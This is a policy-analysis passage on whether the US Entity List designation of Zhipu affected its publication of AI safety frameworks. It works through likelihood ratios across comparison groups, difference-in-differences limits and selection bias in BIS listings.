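Zhipu used its Seoul signature to reassure investors, and the same motive may explain some of its other public gestures, such as answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. Wen Yuheng similarly argued that companies that adopt TC260's recommendations will win users' trust more easily.

Investors do not seem to have asked for much on safety, though. The South China Morning Post reported in mid-June 2026, when Zhipu announced the full release of GLM-5.2, that the company's shares had risen nearly 820% since its public offering. Zhipu had published no results on that model's safeguards. Shortly before the announcement, Anthropic had suspended access to two of its models because of a US export control directive. The suspension probably made customers value a model that no government could switch off, which is separate from safety. Some customers may even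 prefer weaker safeguards, as the complaint about GLM-5.3's refusals suggests.

Foreign governments could give the firms a stronger incentive to publish safety frameworks. The Straits Times reported that some American experts wanted the United States to regulate the use of Chinese models. Analysts at Trivium China, a research firm, said American and Chinese restrictions were leaving Chinese developers less and less room. A published framework could help a company argue that foreign customers should be free to use its models.

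Alibaba and Baidu face an accusation similar to the one against Zhipu. On 8 June 2026, the Pentagon added both to its list of companies that it says support China's military, as the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC noted. That list has different legal effects from the Entity List. If such accusations led companies to advertise their safety work, Alibaba should also have had a reason to publish a framework. Commercial reputation explains why Zhipu displayed its signature, but it doesn't explain well why the company then left out the document that would have made the signature more convincing.

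### How much a missing framework proves

Zhipu's lack of a risk framework is only weak evidence about the sanction's effect. Suppose that one of nine leading developers has a framework and that Zhipu, the listed firm, does not. If the listing has no effect, the probability that a firm picked at random from the nine lacks a framework is 8/9, or about 89%. If the listing makes a framework impossible, the probability that Zhipu lacks one is 1.

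The likelihood ratio compares how well the two hypotheses predict what happened. Here it is 1 divided by 8/9, which is 9/8, or about 1.13. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. Someone who thought the two hypotheses were equally likely would start with odds of 1 to 1 and end with odds of 9 to 8, so the probability that the listing was responsible would rise from 50% to 53%. Someone who started at 25% would end at 27%.

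These numbers happen to match the present situation in China. Of the nine leading Chinese developers SemiAnalysis reviewed, only DeepSeek appears to have published a framework, and none seems to have had one before 3 December 2026. Until then, Zhipu's silence was certain under both hypotheses, so the ratio was exactly 1 and the silence was not evidence for either.

The answer depends on the comparison group. The table uses METR's December 2025 count of the Seoul signatories and the Future of Life Institute's 2026 count, with DeepSeek's policy added.

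| Comparison group | Firms without a framework | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a sanction effect, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Chinese developers, before 3 December 2026 | 9 of 9 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Nine Chinese developers, since 3 December 2026 | 8 of 9 | 1.13 | 53% |
| Twenty Seoul signatories | 8 of 20 | 2.50 | 71% |
| Nine companies in the AI Safety Index | 3 of 9 | 3.00 | 75% |

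The higher ratios are less impressive than they look because most of the companies in the last two groups are American or European and work under different laws and expectations. Comparing Zhipu with them mixes the effect of being on the Entity List with the effect of being Chinese. The Seoul signatories most like Zhipu are MiniMax and 01.AI, and they had no framework either, which brings the ratio back to 1.

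The ratio for the Chinese group is at most 9/8, because that figure assumes the listing rules out a framework completely. If the listing only halved the chance of a framework, from 1/9 to 1/18, the listed firm would lack one with probability 17/18, and the ratio would fall to 17/16, or about 1.06. If the listing instead encouraged safety work and doubled the chance to 2/9, the ratio would be 7/8, so the lack of a framework would be slight evidence against such an effect.

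Zhipu had no framework in early 2025, December 2025 or mid-2026, but the later checks add no evidence because the same document was still missing. Multiplying the ratios for all three checks would count the same absence three times.

Zhipu's lack of a framework would be more informative if more of its competitors published one. If five more of the nine Chinese developers released frameworks and Zhipu did not, the ratio would rise to 3. A framework from Zhipu would be more informative still, because it would disprove the hypothesis that the listing makes publishing one impossible.

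The same reasoning applies to test results. Chinese developers rarely publish any by the day of release, so silence about one model, such as GLM-5.2, is almost exactly what both hypotheses predict. Disclosure by a listed firm is much rarer and therefore stronger evidence, so Zhipu's disclosure about GLM-5.3 deserves more weight than its silence about GLM-5.2.

### Why a before-and-after comparison fails

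Comparing Zhipu before and after it was added to the Entity List in January 2025 would not isolate the effect of the listing, because too much else changed. That same month, DeepSeek released the model that made Chinese open weights famous. The Paris summit and the launch of China's new safety association followed in February. Zhipu later sold shares to the public and began to build models with serious hacking ability. Any of these events could have changed what Zhipu published.

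Researchers usually deal with this problem by subtracting the change among similar firms that were not put on the Entity List, a method called difference in differences. If Zhipu's disclosure fell by five percentage points and its competitors' fell by two, the estimated effect of the listing would be a fall of three points. The method assumes that Zhipu's disclosure would have changed as much as its competitors' did if Zhipu had not been listed. With only one listed firm, researchers cannot separate the effect of the listing from the effect of anything else specific to that firm.

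The small number of safety reports makes it even harder to tell why a firm's disclosure changed. For example, if Zhipu had released 20 models before the listing and 20 afterwards, and published safety results for two of the first 20 and one of the second 20, its rate of disclosure would have fallen by half. But the difference would be a single report, which the company might have dropped because an employee left or a release was rushed.

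Even a larger change at Zhipu could be due to chance. Suppose researchers measured the change at all nine Chinese developers and found the steepest fall at Zhipu. If the listing had no effect and each firm was equally likely to come last, Zhipu would still come last one time in nine, or about 11%. Researchers commonly want a result that chance would produce at most one time in twenty. With one listed firm, that would require at least 20 comparable developers, and China does not have 20 developers at Zhipu's level.

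The competitors may not be a good comparison either, because the listing could have made them more secretive too. If it affected every Chinese developer equally, subtracting the competitors' change from Zhipu's would give an effect of zero, even if the real effect was large.

Adding other listed firms to the comparison is of limited help. Huawei, SenseTime and iFlytek were already on the Entity List when the first frontier risk frameworks appeared, so there is no pre-listing record of whether they published frameworks to compare with their conduct since.

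### Why BIS's choice of Zhipu matters

The traits that led BIS officials to connect Zhipu's research with the military, and so to list the company, may also affect how it handles safety.

Suppose Zhipu has closer ties to the state than most of its competitors. It might then be used to reporting to officials in private and reluctant to publish details of its tests. To use invented numbers, suppose 5% of developers close to the state publish a framework and 20% of other developers do, whether or not they are listed. If BIS mostly lists companies close to the state, listed firms will publish about a quarter as often as the rest, and listing will appear to discourage publication even though it had no effect.

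The comparison could also be biased in the opposite direction, hiding a real effect of the listing. BIS is more likely to notice a company with advanced models and international ambitions. Such a company can also afford safety staff, has reason to publish for foreign readers, and may sign a pledge like the one in Seoul. If Zhipu would have published much more than its competitors without the listing, becoming less willing to publish could have brought it down to their level, and the comparison would show no difference. The available evidence cannot establish which bias is larger.

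Diplomacy also affects which companies are listed. In June 2026 the Commerce Department held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List, according to a bulletin from Shenzhen's centre for commerce development. A company may therefore be missing from the list because of the timing of negotiations rather than any difference in its conduct.

Those postponed listings could one day provide a better test. If BIS selected the companies for the same reasons as Zhipu and spared them only because of diplomacy, they would resemble listed firms far more closely than ordinary competitors do. If their names became known and they included several developers of advanced models, researchers could compare what listed and spared developers published over the same period.
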